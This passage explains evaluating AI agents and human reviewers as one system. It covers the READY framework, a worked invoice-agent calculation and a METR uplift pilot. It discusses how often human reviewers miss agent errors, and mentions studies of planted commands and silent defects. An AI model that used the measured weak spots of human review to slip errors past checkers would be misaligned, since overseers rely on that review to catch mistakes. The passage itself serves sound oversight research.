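Some evaluators have started to treat the agent and its reviewer as a single system. Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *READY or Not*, start from a required level of reliability and look for the cheapest review policy that achieves it. They applied their framework, READY, to 16 agent systems and 750 questions about medical records, such as whether an intensive-care patient developed a kidney injury within 48 hours of a CT scan. The agent gives a verdict and states its confidence. If the confidence is below a threshold, the verdict goes to a clinician. The reliability of the whole system is then

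reliability = share accepted × success when accepted + share reviewed × success after review

The two systems mentioned earlier, which had almost equal accuracy but needed different amounts of review, were GPT-5.4 and Sonnet 5 in this study. Sonnet 5 needed less review although it was slightly less accurate, so the difference must come from how well its stated confidence separated right verdicts from wrong ones.

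Chatrath and colleagues choose the threshold on one set of cases and test it on another. The policy passes only if the lower confidence bound on its reliability is above the target. If anyone adjusts the threshold after seeing the results, the test must restart with new cases. This is probably stricter than what most companies do, and it guards against choosing a policy that did well by luck.

The weak point is the success rate after review, which READY allows to be either measured with real reviewers or assumed. If it is assumed, Chatrath and colleagues recommend reporting the lowest rate at which the policy would still pass. This makes the assumption much easier to challenge.

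For example, suppose the invoice agent handles 70 of every 100 mismatches alone and gets 96% of them right. It sends the other 30, on which its proposals are right 76% of the time, to a clerk. The company wants 93% of all decisions to be right. The required success rate after review is

(0.93 − 0.70 × 0.96) / 0.30 = 0.86

If the clerk never spoils a correct proposal, meeting the target requires noticing and fixing at least 42% of the wrong ones. At a detection rate of 60%, 94.3% of all decisions would be right. At the 39% from the experiment with silent coding defects, 92.8% would be right, just below the target, and at the 13.6% from Anthropic's experiment, about 91% would be. The same agent could therefore pass or fail depending on the clerk's detection rate, which an evaluation of the agent alone doesn't measure.

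The company would also need roughly 860 new mismatches with known answers, drawn from about 8,600 invoices, to show with 95% confidence that a system with an observed reliability of 94.3% meets the 93% target. It could test the agent's part on stored invoices, but it would have to pay the clerks for their reviews.

A final review of finished work is the easiest kind of checkpoint to test, because the company can save the runs and try hundreds of thresholds on them without running the agent again. A checkpoint in the middle of the workflow is harder to test. If a clerk corrects a purchase order after operation 2, the agent continues from a different state and may do something it has never done before. Chatrath and colleagues point out that testing policies of this kind requires new runs or a good simulation. Most of the checkpoints that task analysis recommends are in the middle, so they take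 the most work to evaluate.

READY counts every failure equally by default, as a plain success rate does, but it can also limit severe losses. The company could require that 93% of decisions be right and that the chance of paying a false account on any invoice stay below one in 10,000. It could use the costs from the task analysis to decide which failures need a separate limit.

The experiments on planted commands, silent defects and oversight strategies measured real reviewers, but they were separate studies of particular agents and aren't repeated for each new model. Among the benchmarks that Xu and colleagues list, CentaurBench comes closer to testing collaboration. In one part, a model does the work itself, and in another it guides a weaker worker. But the worker is also a language model, so the results are weak evidence about tired or overly trusting people.

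METR's pilot study *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) randomly assigned participants to work with either Claude Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6. They had eight hours of active working time to speed up a program for training a model. Participants using Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to reach the result that took eight hours with Opus 4.6, a speed-up of 1.8 times. The pilot measured speed, not whether participants noticed the models' mistakes.

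An accounts department could use the same design before replacing its agent. It would randomly assign clerks to the old or the new agent, give everyone the same invoices and the same time to review them, and count the money lost. Even if the new agent makes half as many errors when it runs alone, it might be no safer in practice if the clerks trust it more and miss twice the share of its errors.
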